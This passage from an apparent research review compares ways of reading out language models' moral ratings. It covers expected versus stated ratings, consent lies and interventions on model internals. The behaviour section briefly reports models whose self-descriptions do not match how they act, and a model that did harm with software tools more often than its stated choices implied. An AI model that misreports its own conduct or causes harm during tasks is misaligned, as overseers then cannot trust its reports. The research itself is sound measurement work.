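The models also agreed with people about as well as people agreed with each other. For the adverts, the human pairwise scores had a rank correlation of 0.85 with experts' direct ratings and 0.91 with the largest Qwen model's expected ratings. The researchers also took 60 pairs of immigration answers that this model and the human scores ranked in opposite orders, and showed them to four new judges who didn't know which order came from which source. The judges sided with the model on 41 of the 42 pairs that had a clear majority. Two of the four judges had co-written the paper, but the result suggests that many of the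 model's apparent errors were errors in the human scores.

In *Machine individuality*, Kriegmair and Wulff (2026) had ten open-weight models rate single words on 14 qualities, such as how concrete, funny or positive they were. With the same prompt for both methods, they collected one greedy rating of each word and five ratings at temperature 1, then compared both with published human averages. The mean of the five correlated more strongly with the human averages than the greedy rating did, by 0.032 on average, and the gain appeared for all ten models and all 14 qualities. Five replies give only a rough estimate of the expected rating, so the exact value would probably do slightly better.

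One of the 14 qualities was morality, but the models rated how closely they related a word to morality or rules, not how wrong anything was, so "murder" and "honesty" could both get a 7. The paper gives no separate figure for how much averaging helped on this quality.

Kirgis's study uses moral cases, human ratings and a single prompt, but only one readout for each model, so it can't show which readout comes closest to human judgements.

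### Correlation, error and spread

Even a perfect experiment might not show that one readout is closest to human judgements, because closeness can be measured in several ways. In an invented example, people's average ratings of four lies are 2.8, 3.2, 4.8 and 5.2, and the ratings of each lie have a standard deviation of 1. A model gives the possible ratings these probabilities.

| | Lie A | Lie B | Lie C | Lie D |
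|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of 3 | 0.7 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 |
| Probability of 4 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0 | 0 |
| Probability of 5 | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.7 | 0.5 |
| Probability of 6 | 0 | 0 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Probability of 7 | 0 | 0 | 0.1 | 0.3 |
| Modal rating | 3 | 3 | 5 | 5 |
| Expected rating | 3.4 | 3.8 | 5.4 | 5.8 |

A researcher could compare people's answers with the model's modal rating, its expected rating or individual replies sampled at temperature 1.

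| Readout | Correlation with people's averages | Mean error | Standard deviation of answers to one lie |
|---|---|---|---|
| Modal rating | 0.98 | 0.2 | 0 |
| Expected rating | 1.00 | 0.6 | 0 |
| Individual replies | about 0.80 | 0.7 | 0.7 to 0.9 |

Each readout does best on a different measure. The expected rating correlates perfectly with people's average ratings, although it is always 0.6 too high. The modal rating has the smallest error but can't distinguish A from B or C from D. Individual replies are the worst guide to people's average view of each lie, but their variety is closest to that of people's answers.

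The expected rating is the best of the three for a researcher who wants to know whether B is worse than A, because it gives a gap of 0.4, the same as people's ratings do. Subtracting 0.6 from every expected rating would remove its error, but the researcher would need human ratings to know how much to subtract.

The same conflict appears in the political texts. The next table gives the results for the largest Qwen model, with five examples in the prompt. Errors are on a scale from 0 to 1 and give extra weight to large misses.

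| | Immigration | Adverts | Speeches |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rank correlation, expected rating | 0.87 | 0.92 | 0.66 |
| Rank correlation, pairwise scores | 0.84 | 0.87 | 0.56 |
| Error, expected rating | 0.20 | 0.17 | 0.29 |
| Error, pairwise scores | 0.16 | 0.19 | 0.19 |

The expected rating came closer to the human ordering of the texts on all three tasks, but the pairwise scores had smaller errors on two of them. Those smaller errors may be partly due to the researchers computing the human scores from pairwise choices too, which may give the two sets of scores a similar spread even if the judgements behind them differ.

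Using error instead of correlation can also change which model comes closest to people. GPT-5's stated ratings of the 144 scenarios in Dillion and colleagues' study had the highest correlation with people's average ratings, at 0.97, but their mean squared error was 1.00, compared with 0.57 for Qwen-3-32B.

A model's ratings can even correlate very highly with people's and still be wrong in most cases. Ohio State University's *Study Shows ChatGPT Cannot Reliably Mirror Human Moral Judgment* (2026) describes an experiment by Matthew Grizzard and colleagues with 60 situations and 940 people. The ratings of two OpenAI models, one of them GPT-4o, correlated highly with people's average ratings but clearly differed from them in 52 of the situations. The models rated good and neutral acts more favourably than people did, and bad acts more harshly. One model used only nine different scores and the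 other 16, while the human averages took 57 different values.

Dillion and colleagues found that GPT-5, GPT-4o-mini and Qwen-3-32B were neither too harsh nor too lenient on average. But an average can't show the pattern Grizzard found, because ratings that are too high for good acts and too low for bad ones cancel out. Expected ratings would separate many of the tied situations, though they would still be too extreme if most of the probability lay near the ends of the scale.

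Correlation is least useful for comparing readouts when the cases are easy. In *Value Entanglement* (2026), the morality ratings of models as different as Qwen3-8B and Kimi K2.5 correlated at 0.98 with people's ratings, and GPT-5.4's correlated at 0.99. Another readout could raise these correlations by at most 0.02. A comparison of readouts therefore needs cases that are close together in wrongness, or a measure other than correlation.

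The spread of a model's repeated replies can also change in the opposite direction from the spread of people's ratings. In the debts example from *Large Language Models Do Not Simulate Human Psychology*, the standard deviation of people's ratings rose from 1.46 to 2.34 when the debts came before the children's food, while GPT-4o-mini's fell from 0.14 to 0.06.

*On the Context Sensitivity of LLM Moral Judgment* (2026) separately tests whether a model reacts to a change in the story as people do, which none of these measures checks directly. It first compares models' answer probabilities with the shares of people who chose each answer, and then tests whether changes in context shift the two in similar ways. Models that did well on the first test often did well on the second, with exceptions such as OpenHermes-2.5-Mistral-7B, whose probabilities were far from people's answers on the original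 scenarios but tracked how those answers shifted. The second test is more relevant to a researcher who changes one detail of a lie to see whether that detail matters.

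## Which readout best reflects the concept the model applies?

A model's scores can match people's ratings even if the model applies a different concept. Suppose people judge lies by how much they interfere with the victim's choice, while a model judges them by how much money the victim loses. If the lies in a study that lose victims more money also interfere more with their choices, the model's scores will still match people's ratings. To tell the concepts apart, a researcher needs to know what makes the scores change.

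Four tests help with this.

| Test | What a good readout does | Example with the lies |
|---|---|---|
| Form | Gives similar scores when only the form of the question changes | The lies keep their order on a scale from 1 to 7 and on one from 0 to 10 |
| Feature | Changes when a feature that defines the concept changes | Consent ratings fall if the lie is about what the person is agreeing to |
| Intervention | Changes when a researcher alters the matching part of the model's internal state | Consent ratings fall after a push towards the model's representation of being deceived |
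| Behaviour | Predicts what the model does in other tasks | The model is least willing to help with the lies it rates worst |

A readout can pass any of these tests for the wrong reason. The graded ratings in Huang's experiments did fairly well on the form test, but so would a model that always answered 6. *Consistency Is Not Validity* (2026) evaluates the consistency and validity of moral judgements separately. It measures consistency by reversing the order of the options, and validity by checking, among other things, whether a judgement withstands the user's premises and whether it matches the moral of a classical fable. According to its subtitle, training models on moral arguments that the models themselves reward makes them "decisive but pliable".

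### Probabilities of sentences and probabilities of answers

The best-known argument for reading probabilities comes from research on grammar. *Prompting is not a substitute for probability measurements in large language models* (Hu and Levy, 2023) compares two ways to test what a model has learned about English. One is to check directly whether the model gives "are" a higher probability than "is" after the words "The keys to the cabinet". The other is to quote those words in a prompt and ask the model which word is most likely to come next. The second method also requires the model to interpret the question and report its own predictions, so the model can fail even if it has learned the grammar.

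Hu and Levy tested six models, all now old, on four tasks. The models had to predict the last word of a sentence, choose the more plausible of two last words (such as "arrow" or "interview" after "The archer released the"), judge whether a single sentence was good English, and choose the better of two sentences. Reading the models' probabilities directly nearly always worked at least as well as prompting them. The two methods agreed less as the task became less like predicting the next word. Hu and Levy conclude that a wrong answer to a prompt doesn't prove that the model lacks the knowledge.

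Hu and Levy compare this to the distinction linguists draw between competence, what a speaker knows, and performance, what the speaker does on a given occasion. Roni Katzir, whom they quote, thinks the distinction doesn't apply to language models. He argues that a person who makes a slip can correct it with more time, but a model's probabilities are fixed by its weights and the text so far, so its behaviour is its competence. Hu and Levy reply that competence could lie in the probabilities the model gives to sentences, and performance in how it responds to questions about them.

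Both of Hu and Levy's methods used token probabilities, so their comparison isn't an argument for option probabilities over stated ratings. When they asked a model whether a sentence was good English, they compared the probabilities of "Yes" and "No" instead of recording what it wrote. The two methods differed in the text whose probability they measured.

| | Grammar | Morality |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of a sentence | "Every child has studied" against "Every child have studied" | "He lied to her about the money" |
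| Probability of an answer about it | "Yes" to "Is this a good sentence of English?" | "6" to "How wrong was the lie?" |

The stated rating, the option probabilities and the response frequency belong in the second row. The argument for the first row works for grammar but not for morality. People mostly write grammatical sentences, so a model trained on their text should assign lower probability to ungrammatical ones. But novels and newspapers often describe lies, thefts and murders, so a sentence that describes one can be very probable however wrong the act is.

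*Auxiliary task demands mask the capabilities of smaller language models* (Hu and Frank, 2024) comes closer to comparing written answers with option probabilities. Hu and Frank borrow the idea of task demands from research on children. These are difficulties unrelated to the ability being tested, such as misunderstanding the question. In one comparison, models answered reasoning problems either by writing the answer or by giving the correct option a higher probability than the alternatives. Models did worse at writing the answer, which is the more demanding task, and the gap was largest for models with fewer parameters and less training.

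Part of that gap may come from different odds of guessing correctly. For one set of problems, the probability method compared the correct answer with a single tempting wrong one, so a model that was guessing would be right about half the time. It would almost never be right if it had to write the answer. Still, having to express a moral verdict as a digit is also a task demand, and the option probabilities may show a distinction that the written digit doesn't. If the pattern that Hu and Frank found continues, this should matter less for today's strongest models than for the small ones whose internals researchers can study.

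### Where answers do better than sentence probabilities

Even outside morality, a model's answers to a question can match human judgments better than sentence probability does. In their study of generics such as "Ducks lay eggs", Abassy and colleagues also measured acceptability without asking a question. They gave each of six small models the start of a statement, such as "Mosquitoes", and calculated the average log-probability of the rest, "carry malaria". Across 84 generics that people had rated, this score correlated with human acceptability at 0.39 to 0.46, depending on the model, while the models' answers to the question correlated at 0.51 to 0.84. A second score, which corrected for sentence length and word frequency, correlated at 0.29 to 0.43.

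The likely reason is that the statements have few words in common. Hu and Levy compared pairs of sentences that differed only in one grammatical feature, so the effects of word frequency and length mostly cancelled out. "Mosquitoes carry malaria" and "Cars have radios" share no words, and their probabilities partly reflect how often people write such things. Two stories about lies would usually differ in many words too.

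The sentence probabilities still mostly rose and fell with the same properties of a statement that affect people's judgements, though the effect was often too weak to establish for a single model. They may therefore be more useful for checking whether a property matters at all than for scoring individual cases.

Sentence completion falls between a bare sentence and a question. *Disambiguating Moral Circuits and Moral Features in Language Models* tested it with the same approving and condemning words as before, on 400 one-sentence scenarios that other researchers had labelled acceptable or unacceptable. For a typical model, a randomly chosen acceptable scenario scored higher than a randomly chosen unacceptable one about 90% of the time. For the worst model, the figure was 73%. So the probabilities of evaluative words contain moral verdicts, at least for easy cases like training a dog to shake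 hands and smothering a baby.

### Can whole-number ratings hide how a concept works?

A concept often depends on several features at once, and one feature can change how much another matters. Generics provide a good example because psychologists have estimated the rule that people seem to follow. It uses P, how common a property is in a kind (from 0 to 100), and C, how strongly the property points to that kind (from −3 to +3):

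acceptability = −1.81 + 0.04P + 1.16C − 0.01(P × C)

The last term is called an interaction. It makes P matter less when C is high.

| | P = 20 | P = 80 | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| C = −1 | −1.97 | 1.03 | 3.00 |
| C = 2 | 0.91 | 2.11 | 1.20 |

If a property is distinctive of a kind, like carrying malaria, people accept the generic statement even when the property is rare. Otherwise, they mostly accept it only when the property is common.

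Abassy and colleagues asked twelve models to rate all three quantities and fitted the same kind of equation. On 582 everyday generics, the interaction was close to zero in each of the six small models. These models gave a single whole number for each quantity, whereas the human figures are averages over many people. The researchers suspected that errors in the models' P and C ratings were hiding the interaction. When they replaced each model's P and C ratings with the averages across all six models, the interaction became stronger in five of them and statistically significant in three.

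This suggests that single whole-number ratings can hide part of a concept's structure, but it doesn't show that expected ratings would reveal it. The averages were taken across six models, not over one model's probabilities, and averaging across models may just give a better estimate of how many ducks lay eggs. The researchers had calculated expected ratings for the small models but used single written ratings in these regressions, so a direct comparison of the two has yet to be made.

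Whole-number ratings can also make two features appear to interact when they don't. Suppose a model's judgement of a mild lie is 3 out of 7, a gain for the liar adds 2, and a cost to the victim adds 3. With both, the judgement should be 8, but the highest rating the model can give is 7. The gain then seems to add 2 points to a harmless lie and only 1 to a costly one, although it adds 2 to the underlying judgement in both cases.

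A similar problem may have affected the results for generics. In an ordinary regression on the models' own ratings, four of the twelve models, all larger or reasoning models, showed a significant interaction. Only one did when the analysis accounted for the scale's upper limit. Using an expected rating doesn't solve this, since it has the same upper limit.

A researcher also has to check that the model interprets the question as intended. When the small models explained their reasoning before rating a generic sentence, the explanations that ended in acceptance often cited correct grammar. Some models may have taken "acceptable" to mean partly "grammatical". On a moral questionnaire, the same word could mean legal, polite or permitted.

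### Which lies undermine consent?

Consent is a good feature test because people's judgements about it are surprising. In Arbel's reward-points story, which comes from Sommers, a clerk lies to a customer about either what the item is (an essential lie) or the points (a material lie). People rated the lie about the points as mattering more to the customer (an average of 6.31 out of 7, compared with 5.46 for the lie about the item), yet they thought the customer had consented more after the lie about the points.

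Legal doctrine implies the opposite, since under it a lie undermines consent more when it matters more to the person's decision. Ordinary people seem to ask instead whether the customer agreed to the thing itself.

Arbel's eight models showed the same pattern. They rated the importance of the lie at 6.41 when it was about the points and 5.00 when it was about the item, and all but Gemini 2.5 Pro also rated consent higher after the lie about the points. If each model were equally likely to rate consent higher after either lie, seven or more of the eight would rate it higher after the lie about the points only 3.5% of the time. That figure assumes the models are independent, which models trained on similar text are not really.

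The pattern is better evidence than a high correlation with human ratings would be. If the models had based their consent ratings on how much the lie harmed the customer, or had repeated the legal rule, the ratings should have shown the opposite pattern. Each conversation also contained only one version of the story, which made the purpose of the study hard to infer.

The models also rated consent differently from fairness. In another of Arbel's stories, a consumer hears that a service has no fees and later finds a $2.99 charge in the small print. Like people, all eight models rated the chance that a court would enforce the charge highest, the consumer's consent lower, and the fairness of the charge lowest.

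Each conversation about the reward points asked for both ratings. If the importance question came first, a 7 there could have acted as an anchor and raised the consent rating. Asking the two questions in separate conversations would rule this out.

The gap between the models' consent ratings for the two lies was still only about a third of the human gap. Rounding and saturation could explain some of the shortfall, because the models' consent ratings were so low. Suppose a model gives these probabilities to its consent ratings (the numbers are invented).

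| | Lie about the item | Lie about the points |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of 1 | 0.80 | 0.60 |
| Probability of 2 | 0.15 | 0.25 |
| Probability of 3 | 0.05 | 0.15 |
| Modal rating | 1 | 1 |
| Expected rating | 1.25 | 1.55 |

A single greedy rating shows no difference between the lies, but the expected rating shows a gap of 0.30. Someone who can only count sampled answers would need about 37 replies to each lie for a gap of that size to be twice its standard error.

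If the model were even more certain, the expected ratings would be nearly the same too. If it gave a rating of 1 a probability of 0.999 in one case and 0.99 in the other, with the rest on 2, the expected ratings would differ by less than 0.01. The log-odds of a 1 would still differ clearly, at 6.9 and 4.6, but it would be hard to say how large a difference in consent that represents.

Arbel used only stated ratings. Each model rated the story while playing many different people, which varied its answers and so made the averages less vulnerable to rounding than a single greedy rating. The averages are still vulnerable to saturation. Gemini 2.5 Pro's consent ratings differed by only −0.10, and we can't tell from the ratings alone whether the model missed the distinction or had too little room on the scale to express it.

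No general correction would fix this, because models can also exaggerate a human effect instead of shrinking it. In Arbel's study of negligence, people judged someone who skipped a safety precaution 5.0 points more harshly on a 21-point scale if most others took the precaution. For the models, the difference was 9.7 points.

### When moral badness gets into other ratings

A consent rating might be low because the model sees little consent, or because the story describes something bad. *Value Entanglement* provides evidence that moral badness can affect ratings of other qualities. The researchers wrote 17 sentences about good and bad acts, and made four versions of each with different numbers of grammatical errors. Models rated how grammatical the sentences were, from −10 to +10. Qwen2.5-7B gave −3.77 to a flawless sentence about someone who abandoned their children at a rest stop, and 9.29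 to one about someone who used their retirement savings to pay for clean water.

The morality of an act also affected models' price ratings. The researchers added an object, such as a watch or a clock, to the background of each act and asked how much the object was worth. Qwen2.5-7B's answers correlated at 0.73 with how moral people thought the act was, but only at 0.30 with the object's price (on a logarithmic scale). The effect on grammar ratings appeared in most open-weight models but not in the closed ones, whereas the effect on price ratings also appeared in some closed models, including GPT-5.4 nano.

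Morality influenced the grammar and price ratings more than the reverse. Moral ratings stayed close to people's and had almost no correlation with grammar or price. When the researchers reversed the direction that represents moral goodness in the model's internal activity, the grammar and price ratings became more accurate. In Qwen2.5-7B, the correlation between price ratings and real prices rose from 0.20 to as much as 0.55.

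This is reassuring for someone who wants to measure wrongness, but less so for someone who wants to measure consent, harm or intention. If models treat the lie about the points as worse because it matters more, and that badness lowers their consent ratings, the ratings would be low overall and the gap smaller than people's. Arbel's data fit this explanation, but they also fit saturation, and Arbel didn't ask how wrong the lies were. A researcher could test the explanation by adding something bad that has nothing to do with consent, such as a clerk who insults another customer. A lower consent rating would show that badness affects it.

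Changing the readout wouldn't help if badness shifts the model's whole distribution towards low numbers. *Value Entanglement* used greedy stated ratings, but the expected rating and the response frequency would shift too.

### Is the score moral at all?

A rating of moral wrongness could instead reflect something broader than morality. *Disambiguating Moral Circuits and Moral Features in Language Models* investigated this in 14 open-weight models using pairs of phrases. Some pairs differed morally, such as comforting versus mocking a crying child, while others differed by a nonmoral standard, such as trimming versus hacking the hedges in front of a historic mansion.

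The researchers looked for attention heads, the parts of a model that bring in information from earlier words, whose output changed the moral verdict. They picked ten in each model and measured those heads' share of the effect on the verdict. The share was the same for moral pairs as for pairs about prudence, manners, taste or evidence, with a ratio of 1.00 (97.5% interval 0.92 to 1.07). Without the word "morally" in the prompt, the ratio was 0.90. The models seem to use much the same components to judge a theft as to judge a rude remark.

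Features, which are patterns of activity that a second program extracts from the model, were even less specific. The ones that had seemed moral mostly responded to the word "morally". They were nearly as active for "The harvest after a season of steady rain is morally" as for a phrase about a moral choice, and much less active for a moral phrase without that word. A researcher who tested them only on moral prompts ending in "morally" could easily have concluded that they represented a moral concept.

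The models could nevertheless tell the standards apart. When asked which standard applied to a pair, they agreed with human annotators 81 to 92% of the time. But this knowledge contributed little to the verdicts. In seven of the eight models where the researchers could test this, removing the direction linked to moral words weakened the preference for the better act by only 2 to 11%.

In the intervention test, a change in the wrongness score doesn't by itself show that the intervention acted on a moral concept. The researchers calculated one direction from non-moral pairs, and adding it made moral, non-moral and purely descriptive phrases all score better in every model. If a push towards "harm" raises the wrongness score of a lie, whoever runs the test should check whether it also lowers the rating of an ugly building.

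The form of the answer also changed the result. In 10 of the 14 models, when the score came from evaluative words, removing the ten heads weakened the moral verdict more than removing any of 20 random sets of heads did. When the model chose between "Option A" and "Option B", this was true in only 6. Some models may choose between two acts through partly different computations from those that produce a word like "wrong".

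### Do interventions favour one readout?

Abassy and colleagues come closest to using an intervention to compare readouts, though they studied generics. For each of six factors, such as how factually accurate a statement is, they found the direction in the model's internal state that best matched the model's own ratings of that factor. They then shifted the state along that direction while the model read a question about acceptability, and measured how the rating changed.

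They did all this twice, once with directions based on expected ratings and once with directions based on the numbers the models wrote. The two sets of effects were almost identical, with correlations between 0.993 and 0.998 in every model. In OLMo-3-7B, the push towards factual accuracy raised acceptability by 2.50 points with one version and 2.44 with the other.

One factor, whether a statement claims too much, gives good reason to think that the directions represent meanings and not just high numbers. It used the same −3 to +3 scale as acceptability, so a push towards higher numbers would have raised acceptability. Pushing along this factor's direction lowered acceptability in all six models.

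The near-perfect agreement supports using written ratings to find a direction across hundreds of items, where rounding errors mostly cancel out. It is weaker evidence for using them to measure a single case. In both versions, the researchers measured the outcome with the expected rating, so the study doesn't show whether the models' written ratings would have moved as well. When statements swapped positions along the direction for how striking a property is, the expected rating changed by at most 0.07, and a change that small would almost never alter the written digit on a single lie.

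Log-odds can detect even smaller changes, but they also react to meaningless ones. At one strength, Shi's push along the direction for rules and consequences changed the log-odds by 1.7 on average, while pushes in two random directions, which should have no meaning, changed them by 0.8 and 0.6. An intervention scored by log-odds therefore needs a push in a random direction for comparison.

### Do ratings predict behaviour?

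The largest behaviour test so far used models' ratings of themselves. Twenty-five models rated statements about five of their own traits, such as caution and verbosity, and Contreras then collected 2,500 of their replies to ordinary requests. People rated a sample of 300 replies for the same traits. If the models' self-ratings reflect how they behave, the two sets of ratings should agree.

The models' ratings of their own traits barely matched people's ratings of them, with an average correlation of 0.09 (95% interval −0.07 to 0.18). Noise in the human ratings can't explain this, since it would still have allowed correlations of 0.55 to 0.78. People saw clear differences in how guarded the models were, but the models' own ratings of this trait correlated with those differences at −0.14. Claude Opus 4.6 rated itself as much less guarded than the average model, while people rated it as slightly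 more guarded. Verbosity was a partial exception, with a correlation of 0.40, although self-rated verbosity hardly predicted how many words a model wrote (0.12).

The choice of readout can't explain the gap either, because the average of 30 sampled ratings and the expected rating agreed almost perfectly in this study. A score can be extremely reliable and give the same result under two readouts, yet provide almost no information about behaviour.

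Contreras's results on self-ratings do not show that models' ratings of acts are equally uninformative. A model that rates itself is making a claim about how it behaves in other situations. In Contreras's study, each question came in a fresh conversation, so the model had no record of its other replies. Contreras suggests that training teaches models to describe themselves as helpful assistants without making their behaviour match. When a model rates a lie, by contrast, the facts it needs are in the prompt, and it only has to apply a concept to them.

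The correlations also measure different things. Contreras asked whether the model that rates itself highest on a trait shows it most. Someone studying a single model's concept of harm wants to know whether that model is more likely to warn people about, or refuse to help with, the lies it rates as more harmful. A model could pass that test even if its ratings of its own traits were useless. It could also fail for reasons unrelated to its concept of harm. A model may rate a lie as very wrong and then tell it, just as people sometimes do things they sincerely believe are wrong.

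Anyone who runs such a test should have people judge the behaviour. For one trait, how well a model adapts to and engages with the user, self-ratings correlated at 0.53 with other language models' scores for the replies, but only at 0.18 with human scores. If only language models had judged the replies, the self-ratings would have looked fairly valid.

The best evidence on moral verdicts so far is mixed. In the conflicts between a goal and avoiding harm, Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct nearly always acted on a choice it had already stated, but it did harm far more often with software tools than its option probabilities suggested. That difference is between averages, so the probability of the harmful option may still have been highest in the conflicts where the model was most likely to do harm. A researcher comparing cases would need to know whether it was.

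### What nobody has tested

No published study seems to have run any of the four tests on all three readouts for a moral concept. Huang's form test compared stated ratings with counted answers but left out token probabilities. Arbel's feature test used only stated ratings. Each moral intervention used only one readout, either stated ratings or token probabilities. The behaviour test on harmful choices compared option probabilities with actions but did not include stated ratings of how wrong the harm was.

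The consent story would make a small first experiment. With an open-weight model, a researcher could record the written rating, the option probabilities and a hundred sampled answers for both lies, using several forms of the question. The researcher could then repeat the measurements after a push along a direction for deception, and again after a push in a random direction. If only the expected rating separated the two lies, and did so in every form, that would be a good reason to prefer it. If all three readouts separated them equally well, the choice could depend on cost and access.
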